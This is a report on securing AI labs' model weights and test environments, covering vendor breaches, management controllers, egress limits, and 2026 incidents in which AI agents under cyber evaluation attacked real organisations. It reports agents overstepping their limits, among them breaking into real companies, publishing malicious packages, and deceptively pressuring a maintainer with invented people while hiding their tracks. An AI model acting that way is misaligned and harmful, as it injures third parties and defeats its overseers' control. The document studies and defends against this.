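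The gamblers became part of the story in April 2018, when Darktrace's chief executive, Nicole Eagan, told it at a conference in London. In her version, the attackers got in through the thermometer, found the database of high rollers and pulled it out through the thermostat. Business Insider reported her remarks, and most later versions seem to go back to that article.

Eagan may have known details that the report left out to protect a customer. But the casino has never been named, no investigator outside Darktrace has confirmed either version, and the company had a product to sell. The story is fair evidence that data left a network through a fish tank's controls, but weak evidence that the attackers entered that way or stole a database. The better-documented Target breach of 2013 began with a refrigeration contractor's account, though it is often cited as an attack through the air conditioning.

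### What a data centre adds

Networked controllers run the pumps, chillers, batteries and switches that power and cool an AI data centre. An attacker who took them over could stop a training run or perhaps damage hardware, but could not steal weights directly from the controllers, because they hold none. The controllers matter for theft only if they share a network or credentials with more valuable systems, or if an attacker uses them to cause an emergency in which staff hurriedly open doors and racks.

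Someone who controls a building's badge database can let a person into the room where a model's weights are stored, and that person could carry them out on a hard drive. Encrypting the stored weights helps a lot, as long as the keys aren't in the same room. Companies that rent data-centre space also depend on the operator's records. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that hackers had obtained customers' logins for the support websites of two large Asian data-centre operators, GDS and ST Telemedia. Both operators said that customers' computing systems weren't at risk, but such websites can be used to arrange visits and maintenance.

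The most dangerous equipment is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside most servers that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. It has its own software and network connection, and it works even when the server is switched off. It can change the server's firmware and load a different operating system. Endpoint protection on the server can't detect any of this, so a lab should assume that anyone who controls the management controller also controls the server and, if it is an inference server, has a path to the weights.

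Attackers have used these controllers. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found that malicious software in the management controllers of HP servers had repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in a widely used brand of controller software to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. CISA didn't describe the attacks.

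### How strong the evidence is

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of anyone taking model weights through building equipment. The table shows how strong the public evidence is for this and for some less ambitious attacks.

| What an attacker might do | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Take customer data from support, sales or analytics software | Okta, Mixpanel and WorkOS, each with a company's own account | Strong |
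| Go from business software to internal code or systems | Cloudflare after the Okta breach, and the authorised test at OpenAI | Strong |
| Attack servers from a camera already inside the network | S-RM's account of one unnamed victim | Moderate |
| Take over a server through its management controller | Amnpardaz's findings and CISA's list | Moderate, with few details |
| Take data out through building controls | Darktrace's fish tank | Weak |
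| Take weights through building equipment | None | Expert judgement only |

Official guidance on building equipment is mostly based on known flaws, attacks in other industries and expert judgement. RAND's requirement that labs secure even their air conditioners came from interviews and an analysis of possible attacks, not from an actual theft. *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers* (2023), from the US National Security Agency and CISA, is based largely on what an attacker could do with such a controller. CISA and the US Department of Energy had stronger evidence for their 2022 warning about backup power supplies, because attackers were already getting into ones connected to the internet, often with the factory password.

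The lack of a known case is partly due to a lack of records, because cameras and building controllers keep few logs and a victim who traced a theft to one might not publish it. But most attackers probably avoid this equipment because stolen credentials and fake job interviews are easier. A lab with limited time should therefore secure its business software and management controllers first. A state that spends a year on one lab is more likely to target the cooling system, so building equipment matters more for a lab aiming at SL4.

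### Defences for each kind

**Monitoring tools** should receive data without being able to log in to the machines that send it. This change closed most of the paths in the worked example. Many monitoring products can also run commands on the machines they monitor, and a lab should turn this feature off on machines near the weights. It should also strip passwords and tokens from logs before storing them. At an AI company, logs may contain everything an agent read or wrote. Bot Mutiny reports that Warp, which makes a coding environment for agents, exposed some of its agent logs this year when an attacker exploited one of its vendors.

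**Business software** should be off the public internet unless customers need it. WorkOS's blanket block is a good model because nobody has to remember to block each tool. Public systems such as help forums need a login that can't be used to get an employee's session on another system. A limit on how many records one account can fetch in an hour would have slowed the copying at WorkOS and given staff more time to notice it. Support staff should delete session tokens from customers' files as soon as they arrive. After a vendor is breached, the lab has to replace every credential the vendor held, including those that seem unused, since Cloudflare's intruder needed only four. An internal AI tool should have no more access than the employee using it, and a second person should approve any change it makes to other people's machines.

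**Cameras, badge readers and building controls** belong on their own network, with no route to office computers or research machines. That network can send temperature readings to the security team without accepting commands in return. Staff should change factory passwords and disconnect devices that no longer get updates. The casino mistakenly thought it had isolated its fish tank, so someone also needs to test the separation by trying to reach a server from a camera's network socket.

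Securing building equipment can cause harm. If a cooling engineer has to wait an hour for a login while the chips overheat, the delay may do more damage than an intruder would have. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore tells operators in its *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023) to weigh safety and reliability alongside security. On-site manual controls that work when the network is down let a lab be strict about remote access without putting the cooling at risk.

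**Management controllers** need regular updates, unique passwords and a separate network that only a few administrators' machines can reach. The National Security Agency and CISA advise taking these steps even for controllers that nobody uses. In 2023, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to take any management interface off the public internet, or put strong access controls in front of it, within 14 days of finding it exposed. A lab could adopt the same deadline.

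Each of these systems needs an owner, a named person who installs updates, answers alerts and has the authority to unplug it. For building equipment, the owner will usually work in facilities and need a partner on the security team. A lab can enforce ownership by disconnecting any system that has no owner after, for example, 30 days. Cooling and fire controls must stay connected, so the head of facilities should own those by default.

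## Limiting what contractors, vendors and test partners can reach

Outside firms maintain a lab's buildings, supply people who write and grade its training material, and test its models before release. All need some access, but the lab can't update their computers or choose whom they hire. In 2026, outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model through one of the company's vendors, and agents from three labs broke into real companies while running in one test partner's environments.

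### A refrigeration contractor's account at Target

In autumn 2013, intruders stole a password from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and used it to enter the network of the US retailer Target. Fazio's connection to Target was only for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects, so the intruders could have used a stationery supplier's account in much the same way. Many retellings describe an attack through the air conditioning, partly because early coverage guessed that Fazio monitored store temperatures remotely, which Fazio denied in February 2014.

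They then installed malware on Target's tills and took about 40 million card numbers, along with the contact details of up to 70 million customers. The public record doesn't fully show how they got from the contractor's account to the tills. US Senate committee staff who studied the breach in March 2014 concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Target's security software raised alerts from November 30, but nobody acted on them. The company confirmed the breach only after the Justice Department contacted it on December 12.

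Target then disabled some vendor accounts, reduced the permissions of others, divided its network more strictly and reset the passwords of 445,000 staff and contractors. Putting the cooling controls on their own network would not have stopped this attack, though it is good advice for other reasons. A lab also has to check the ordinary business systems its contractors log in to, such as the invoicing system.

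### Weights leaked by people allowed to have them

Canceling a contractor's account doesn't take back files the lab has already handed over. After the LLaMA leak of March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the copies kept spreading. Meta continued to approve researchers for access, and that July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had better models by then, so the leak probably did the company little harm, and Mensch only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

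Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden identifying mark. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the lab can tell which customer leaked it. That may discourage leaks, though a watermark can't reverse one that has already happened.

In both leaks, the recipients had permission to hold the files, so there was no intrusion for better monitoring to catch. A lab can avoid this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting outsiders use the model there. Some work, such as research on a model's internal calculations, requires access to the weights. The lab can let those researchers work on a machine that it controls and that they can't copy the files from.

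### From Mercor to Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work but kept control of the weights. A small group began using the model without authorisation on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

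The reported chain begins with the breach of the open-source package LiteLLM, whose reported victims included Mercor, a company that supplies AI labs with specialists to produce training material. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relates, Bloomberg reported that the hackers obtained information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, and that the Mythos group used it to guess where the model was. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The evidence for the links in this chain varies:

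| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM breach reached Mercor | Press reports |
| Information from Mercor helped the group guess Mythos's location | Bloomberg |
| A contractor's employee was in the group, and the group used Mythos regularly | Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Someone may have gained access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic, which confirmed only that it was investigating a report of this |
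| The access didn't extend beyond that environment or affect core systems | Anthropic, which had found no evidence that it did |

The role of the Mercor data is the least certain part. The Next Web says the group guessed the address because it knew how Anthropic names its models' web addresses, but the group might have learned that elsewhere. Knowing an address shouldn't be enough to use a model. If Bloomberg's account is right, the more important failure was that a contractor's access, meant for other work, also allowed use of Mythos.

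The group used the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut the group out, but Bloomberg reported on April 21, two weeks after the launch, that the group still had access. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. Neither news account describes what Anthropic or the vendor changed afterwards.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The calculation for 50 trusted employees supports him, since far more people were involved here. Lindner also inferred that China must already have access to the model. This is possible, but one group getting in through a contractor is weak evidence for it.

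### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Labs also hire outside companies to measure how good their models are at hacking. The security company Irregular runs such tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In each test, a model must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden flag. As in OpenAI's own tests, the filters that usually stop models from hacking were off.

Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environments did have it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection. Irregular also called the access unintentional in a blog post that CyberScoop quotes. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during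 testing* said that the connection was there to make the tests realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. On either account, the companies lacked a shared and tested understanding of what the agents could reach.

Anthropic began searching its old tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had found the six runs, in three incidents, among the 141,006 it searched. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Meta then disclosed that its model had made almost the same mistake, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*.

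| Agent | What it did outside the test | Whether it recognised a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Took credentials and customer data from a company with the fictional target's name, and deleted records | Yes, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Considered it, then dismissed it |
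| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, late in the run, and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| An OpenAI model | Broke into a real website and used credentials it found there | Apparently not |
| A Meta model | Broke into a real company with the fictional target's name | Unclear |

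The victims' defences were not much help. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public package registry PyPI automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but by then the agent had obtained the security company's credentials. Anthropic had run the tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the mistake didn't also give the agents a path back into the lab.

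Anthropic's July search missed its fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6 and had happened in January. The company had relied on AI agents to review only runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and it had wrongly left out the set of transcripts containing this incident. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

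The first search failed for much the same reason as the tests. Anthropic trusted its own records of which environments were offline. A lab looking for escaped agents should also search the environments it believes are sealed, as Anthropic eventually did.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports Irregular's statement that the incidents involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That fairly describes how the agents got online, but it makes the supervision look worse, because the agents needed no rare flaw. Each run in Anthropic's incidents also involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching could have had many hours to stop it.

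### The UK institute's deliberate connection

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, according to its *Incident Report*. It also switched off the labs' filters against hacking. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, and in ten of those runs the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, according to IST's analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

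In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When the maintainer refused, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

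The agents in separate runs also found one another, as OpenAI's agents had through the package cache. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to cooperate, and later agents used the accounts it left behind. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub token that another lab's agent exposed. A test partner that runs models from several labs therefore has to keep them apart outside its network as well as inside.

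AISI noticed the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. This was far faster than the response to the Irregular incidents, although the agents had already been active for up to three days. The agents never tried to break out of their virtual machines or attack AISI's other systems.

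AISI now requires a reason for any internet access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer the institute's standard practice.

### A fault in the environment or in the model

The simplest explanation for these incidents is that people built the tests badly. A model told to attack a company and falsely assured that everything around it is simulated will probably attack whatever it can reach. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the incidents showed "how little care" had gone into designing and securing such tests. The other explanation is that the models ignored good evidence that they were harming real people, and would do so again elsewhere.

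Anthropic's initial position was close to the first view. On July 30, it judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic pointed out that the models' written reasoning had described their surroundings as a simulation, and that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

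By August 31, Anthropic attributed the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought that the false statement about internet access and the fictional company's real name had contributed.

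On September 9, Anthropic withdrew part of its July argument, conceding that the models' statements had been too weak a basis for its confident conclusions about their beliefs. Several experiments had changed its view. In one, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another, researchers showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system. This suggests that the original agent had enough evidence but interpreted it in a way that suited its task.

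The internal research model's decision to stop the attack, the most reassuring point in the July account, may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack.

The Opus 4.7 incident better supports the environment explanation. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and its instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the incident that did the most serious damage to a victim's data.

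AISI's case helps separate the two explanations because nobody there told the agents they were offline. Mythos 5 still attacked real people, so a false statement about the internet can't be the whole cause. The models also behaved differently in broadly the same setting, with Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The comparison is rough because the runs used two different simulated networks, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to succeed.

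*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes AISI's experiments with simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty in its own study of the AISI case, published the same day, as Arghire reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

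In these replications, a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct, so its behaviour may not predict what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence. That seems right, because Mythos 5 also excused its behaviour by calling its surroundings simulated, even though the targets were real.

The limitation matters more for claims that newer models have improved. In Anthropic's replication of its misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the difference, but newer models may also be better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on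 this point.

The evidence supports both explanations. The environments explain why the agents could reach real systems, and the models' faults explain much of what they did there. Anthropic's later account is more credible than its first because it rests on experiments and puts more blame on the company's own product. But most of the evidence about the Irregular incidents comes from Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate them independently, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published its findings.

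A lab should fix the test environment first. A sealed network would have prevented all of the Irregular incidents, whichever model was being tested, whereas even the newer models' rate of 30% would be far too high for tests that partners repeat thousands of times. AISI (2026) also concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The fix is urgent because the evidence on the models suggests that an agent will often use a connection someone left open by mistake.

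### Checks on a partner's access

The lab and its partner should **write down their assumptions about the network, and both should test them**. One page can state which machines the agents run on, which addresses those machines may contact, which systems the agents may attack, which safeguards are off and who is watching. The lab and the partner then separately try to reach the internet from inside the environment. They need to repeat the test before each set of runs, because someone may have changed a setting. Neither company should rely on the other's word, because doing so is more or less what went wrong between Anthropic and Irregular.

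The agents' instructions should come from the same page. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the network is misconfigured, the order still applies, but a claim that the model has no access would be false and would give it a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. Partners also have to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. Fictional companies need web addresses that no real company can own, such as those ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for this purpose. This would probably have prevented the attacks on real companies that happened to share a fictional target's name.

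Accounts should expire unless someone at the lab renews them. Expiry also closes accounts that everyone has forgotten, like the ones Cloudflare failed to replace after the Okta breach. Each person at a contractor needs a separate account that opens only the models and systems their work requires. With Mythos, this rule would have mattered more than a less predictable address. Separate accounts also make an investigation easier, since investigators can't tell from a shared account which of a vendor's employees used it.

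Partners should work on separate infrastructure, with no route from their environment to the lab's research network. Anthropic had this separation during the Irregular tests. It now also asks partners to block all outside connections from a test environment except the one to the model, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the environment, where the agent can't take them. If a partner needs internet access for an unreleased model, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

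Partners are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its internet-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. The lab should give each partner its own keys with a daily usage limit, so that a thief can do less damage and unusual use is easier to spot.

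Finally, the contract should set out **duties to report**, with a deadline in hours. Anthropic found its three incidents on July 24 and told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI about its case on July 29. AISI contained its incident on July 28 but told OpenAI on August 3. These delays are short for an ordinary breach, but an agent can do a lot in six days, and other labs may be using the same faulty environment. A partner should therefore warn every affected client as soon as it discovers a shared fault, even before it knows whether any agent has exploited it. Labs should have the same duty to report to partners, because Anthropic was the one that discovered Irregular's mistake.

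The contract should also cover what the partner knows about the lab. If a vendor loses documents that describe the lab's systems, as Mercor reportedly did, the lab needs to know exactly what they contained so it can change any addresses, names or procedures that would help an intruder.

These checks can further restrict outside testers, who often get too little time and access already. A tester who can't examine a model properly may miss a dangerous ability, and a test without internet access may underestimate what the model could do for a real attacker. AISI is trying to keep some realism by allowing particular connections and blocking the rest. For a small tester that can't afford such controls, the lab could build and run the test environment itself and let the tester choose the tasks and read the full results. The tester would lose some independence because the lab would control the machines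 that produce the evidence, so the tester should be free to inspect those machines and publish what it finds.

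## Separating systems and limiting outbound traffic

A lab that has sealed its partners' test environments still has hundreds of its own systems to separate. It would usually start by removing connections that nobody needs, which is cheap and quick. The last measures, such as encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, matter most against attacks by states and can take years to put in place.

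### Removing connections that nobody needs

Removing a connection protects a system even from flaws nobody has found yet, such as the one that reopened the agents' route through OpenAI's package cache in July.

The lab's map shows which connections exist but not which ones people use. To find out, the lab can record traffic for several weeks, ask each system's owner about the connections that look idle, and block those before deleting them. Blocking first matters because a connection that staff need only once a year, such as one used to restore a backup, will also look idle. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for labs' heads of security, proposes recording which internet domains employees use, with their consent, so that the lab learns in advance what a stricter network would break.

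The safest rule for outbound traffic is to block everything except named destinations. Anthropic set its computing clusters to do this as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026.

Removed connections between systems tend to reappear. An engineer opens one to fix an outage and forgets to close it, or two harmless changes combine to create a path that neither engineer intended. OpenAI warns that such gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A lab therefore needs software that regularly compares the live network with the list of approved connections, and every exception to the list needs an expiry date.

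### Dividing the network

Some connections have to stay, so the next step is to divide the network into zones with a few guarded connections between them. An intruder who compromises one system can then reach only the others in its zone, unless the guard on one of those connections also fails.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from several labs, sets out a strict version of this. Its outer zone is an air-gapped research network, with no connection to any outside network. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold only the systems that must read the weights, such as those for training and inference. Only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in confined environments in the outer zone, because no human has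 fully reviewed the experiments' code.

An air-gapped network like this can't serve a model to the public. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research, when a model may be worth more used internally than sold. A lab that sells access to the same model has to run copies on servers that customers' requests can reach, and the air gap doesn't protect those copies.

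Training clusters are hard to divide further. Their chips constantly exchange intermediate results at very high speed, so a firewall between them would slow training down. The lab therefore has to treat the whole cluster as one zone and guard its edge, even though the zone contains a lot of valuable material. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, describes these data centres as an unprecedented concentration of value because they hold weights, proprietary algorithms and training data together. Training one model across several sites is harder still. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between enclaves and require staff to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which they accept may make such training infeasible.

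Separating systems also protects less against harmful data coming in than against data going out. Training needs huge amounts of outside material, and some of it may be designed to corrupt the model. The essay *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such sabotage could be much easier than theft once a lab has restricted its outbound traffic. Thiergart and colleagues propose screening all outside data in a separate staging area, but they concede that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

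A service that several zones share can undo the separation between them. If a login system, backup server or monitoring tool connects to every zone, an intruder who controls it can reach them all. OpenAI's package cache was a service of this kind. Cloud networks are also vulnerable because they are defined by software settings, and anyone who can change the settings can remove the boundary. By July 19, OpenAI's agents were administrators of a research cluster and had created public entry points to it.

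### A separate credential for each workload

A workload is a job running on the lab's machines, such as one agent's attempt at one task. When many workloads share a credential, as they did for OpenAI's package cache, responders can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

If each workload has its own credential, the lab can limit that credential to what the job needs, trace every request made with it, and revoke it without revoking others. If the credential also expires when the job ends, a later agent that finds it in a file or a note can't use it. Programs need their own credentials too, and Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. It has also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

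An agent can still misuse its own credential until it expires. OpenAI's agents got from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access to a cluster in less than 13 hours, so a credential that lasts a day might barely have slowed them. Expiry times also don't help if an intruder steals the key that signs the credentials and makes new ones, as the agents did in July. A lab can keep signing keys in a separate hardware device that signs requests but never releases the key.

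Old software often can't handle credentials that change every hour, so somebody gives it a permanent password stored in a file. The lab's map should show each of these exceptions, with an arrow from wherever the password is stored.

### Two people for access to weights

Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account, but they don't prevent misuse by an employee who is entitled to request access. A lab can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve each request. In a May 2025 report on its security, Anthropic described a system in which an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

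The earlier sum for 50 trusted employees shows how much this can help. It gave a 64% chance that at least one would leak the weights. The chance that at least two would is 26%, and those two would still have to find each other. Cutting the number of people helps even more:

| People with access | At least one would leak | At least two would leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |

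The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how small the group who can read the weight files has to be. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests giving most researchers a restricted interface that lets them run a model or an experiment without being able to copy the files. This would allow the group to be small without stopping everyone else's work.

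The calculation holds only if the second person actually checks each request. Someone who approves 30 requests a day will soon approve them by habit, and a dishonest employee can give an honest colleague a plausible reason. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two to be a specially vetted custodian, and suggest splitting the cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. In 2025, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope for its whole set of controls, and defined them to include anyone who could request temporary access to the systems that process weights.

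Two-person approval doesn't restrict programs that read the weights during normal operation. An inference server loads them without approval, so an intruder who takes over the server can read them without approval too.

### Weights that only approved hardware can read

Ordinary disk encryption protects weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. To get the decryption key, the chip must first prove its identity and what software it is running by signing a measurement with a secret built into the hardware. A separate key server checks this proof, called attestation, and withholds the key if anything doesn't match.

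A thief who copies the encrypted files or steals a drive then can't use what they took. Good confidential computing would also help against an intruder who controls the server around the chip, perhaps through its management controller. It would not stop approved software with a flaw from leaking the weights, and it can't restrict a model's answers.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, though the technology wasn't ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found large gaps in March 2026. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't enforce it alone. Chip makers also don't claim that their products resist physical attacks, and a state that got into a data centre would certainly try those. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs have to press suppliers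 for them long before they're needed.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the standard is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access later. A system like this might have prevented the Miqu leak, in which a customer's employee released a model that Mistral had shared.

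There is little public evidence that it works. OPAQUE reports that it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, but the downloadable demonstration runs as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. A developer would have to test the real hardware separately. Even then, the key server can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted a chip's secret, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this type.

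If the lab keeps a spare key in case the hardware fails, a thief can try to steal the spare. RAND's SL5 therefore allows no way to recover a lost key, so one mistake could destroy a copy of weights that took months to train.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Model weights are unusually large for something so valuable, so a lab can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the zone that holds them. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

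| Outbound limit | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Half-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years |

The last row roughly matches RAND's example for SL4, which allows no more than 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year. The calculation assumes that the thief wants a full-size copy and can use the whole connection. Developers routinely compress models with some loss of quality, and a thief may accept that loss. The Miqu model, for example, was a compressed copy. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing.

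A limit on outbound traffic gives the lab more time to notice a theft, but the lab still needs a way to detect it. The intruders at SolarWinds went undetected for about nine months after their first malicious release, long enough to copy a terabyte nearly three times at 1 megabit per second. If open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, though, a theft that takes a year may no longer be worth the trouble.

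Anthropic is the clearest public example of a lab that uses such limits. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the secure environments that hold its weights. If the company sees unusual bandwidth use that may be a theft, its systems can block the traffic. Over time, it wants limits low enough that even an intruder who has thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very hard to copy the weights undetected. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, but said that setting one had also helped by forcing it to learn how data was leaving its systems. It described the limits as a step towards an air gap, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

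RAND's experts had a heated debate about whether limiting outbound traffic works. Some thought a limit would be incredibly useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be both ineffective and very disruptive. They may have had different systems in mind. A research enclave can get by with sending out only short summaries of its results, but a popular public service has to send responses to all its customers. Suppose those customers receive a million tokens a second in total, at about four bytes each. The limit would have to be at least 32 megabits per second, and a terabyte could leave at that speed in under three days.

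Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that limiting outbound traffic works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send. They suggest keeping data-heavy systems inside the enclave, removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, and combining results into summaries. They haven't decided what the limit should be, but they want hardware to enforce it so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.

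*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends allowing inference servers to send messages only in reply to incoming requests. A compromised server then can't start sending data out on its own, but a thief who is also a customer could still send requests and get the data in the replies.

Exceptions are again the likely point of failure. A lab that trains in one data centre and serves customers from another has to move whole checkpoints between them, and each would take 93 days under the limit. Engineers will want a fast link that is exempt, which a thief could also use. Moving checkpoints on encrypted drives, with two people in charge of them, avoids the need for this link. Several exits can also defeat the limit if each has its own allowance, so the lab has to apply the limit to their total.

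### Why a traffic limit doesn't contain an agent

An escaped agent can act on outside systems without moving its weights, because it only needs to send commands and receive replies, which are small. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the actions that OpenAI's agents took in its systems. If each had required 10 kilobytes of outbound data, which is a guess, the total would have been 176 megabytes. A connection limited to 1 megabit per second could have carried that in 24 minutes. Even at the 13-kilobit-per-second limit, under which a terabyte would take 20 years to send, it would have taken about 31 hours, which is less time than the attack lasted.

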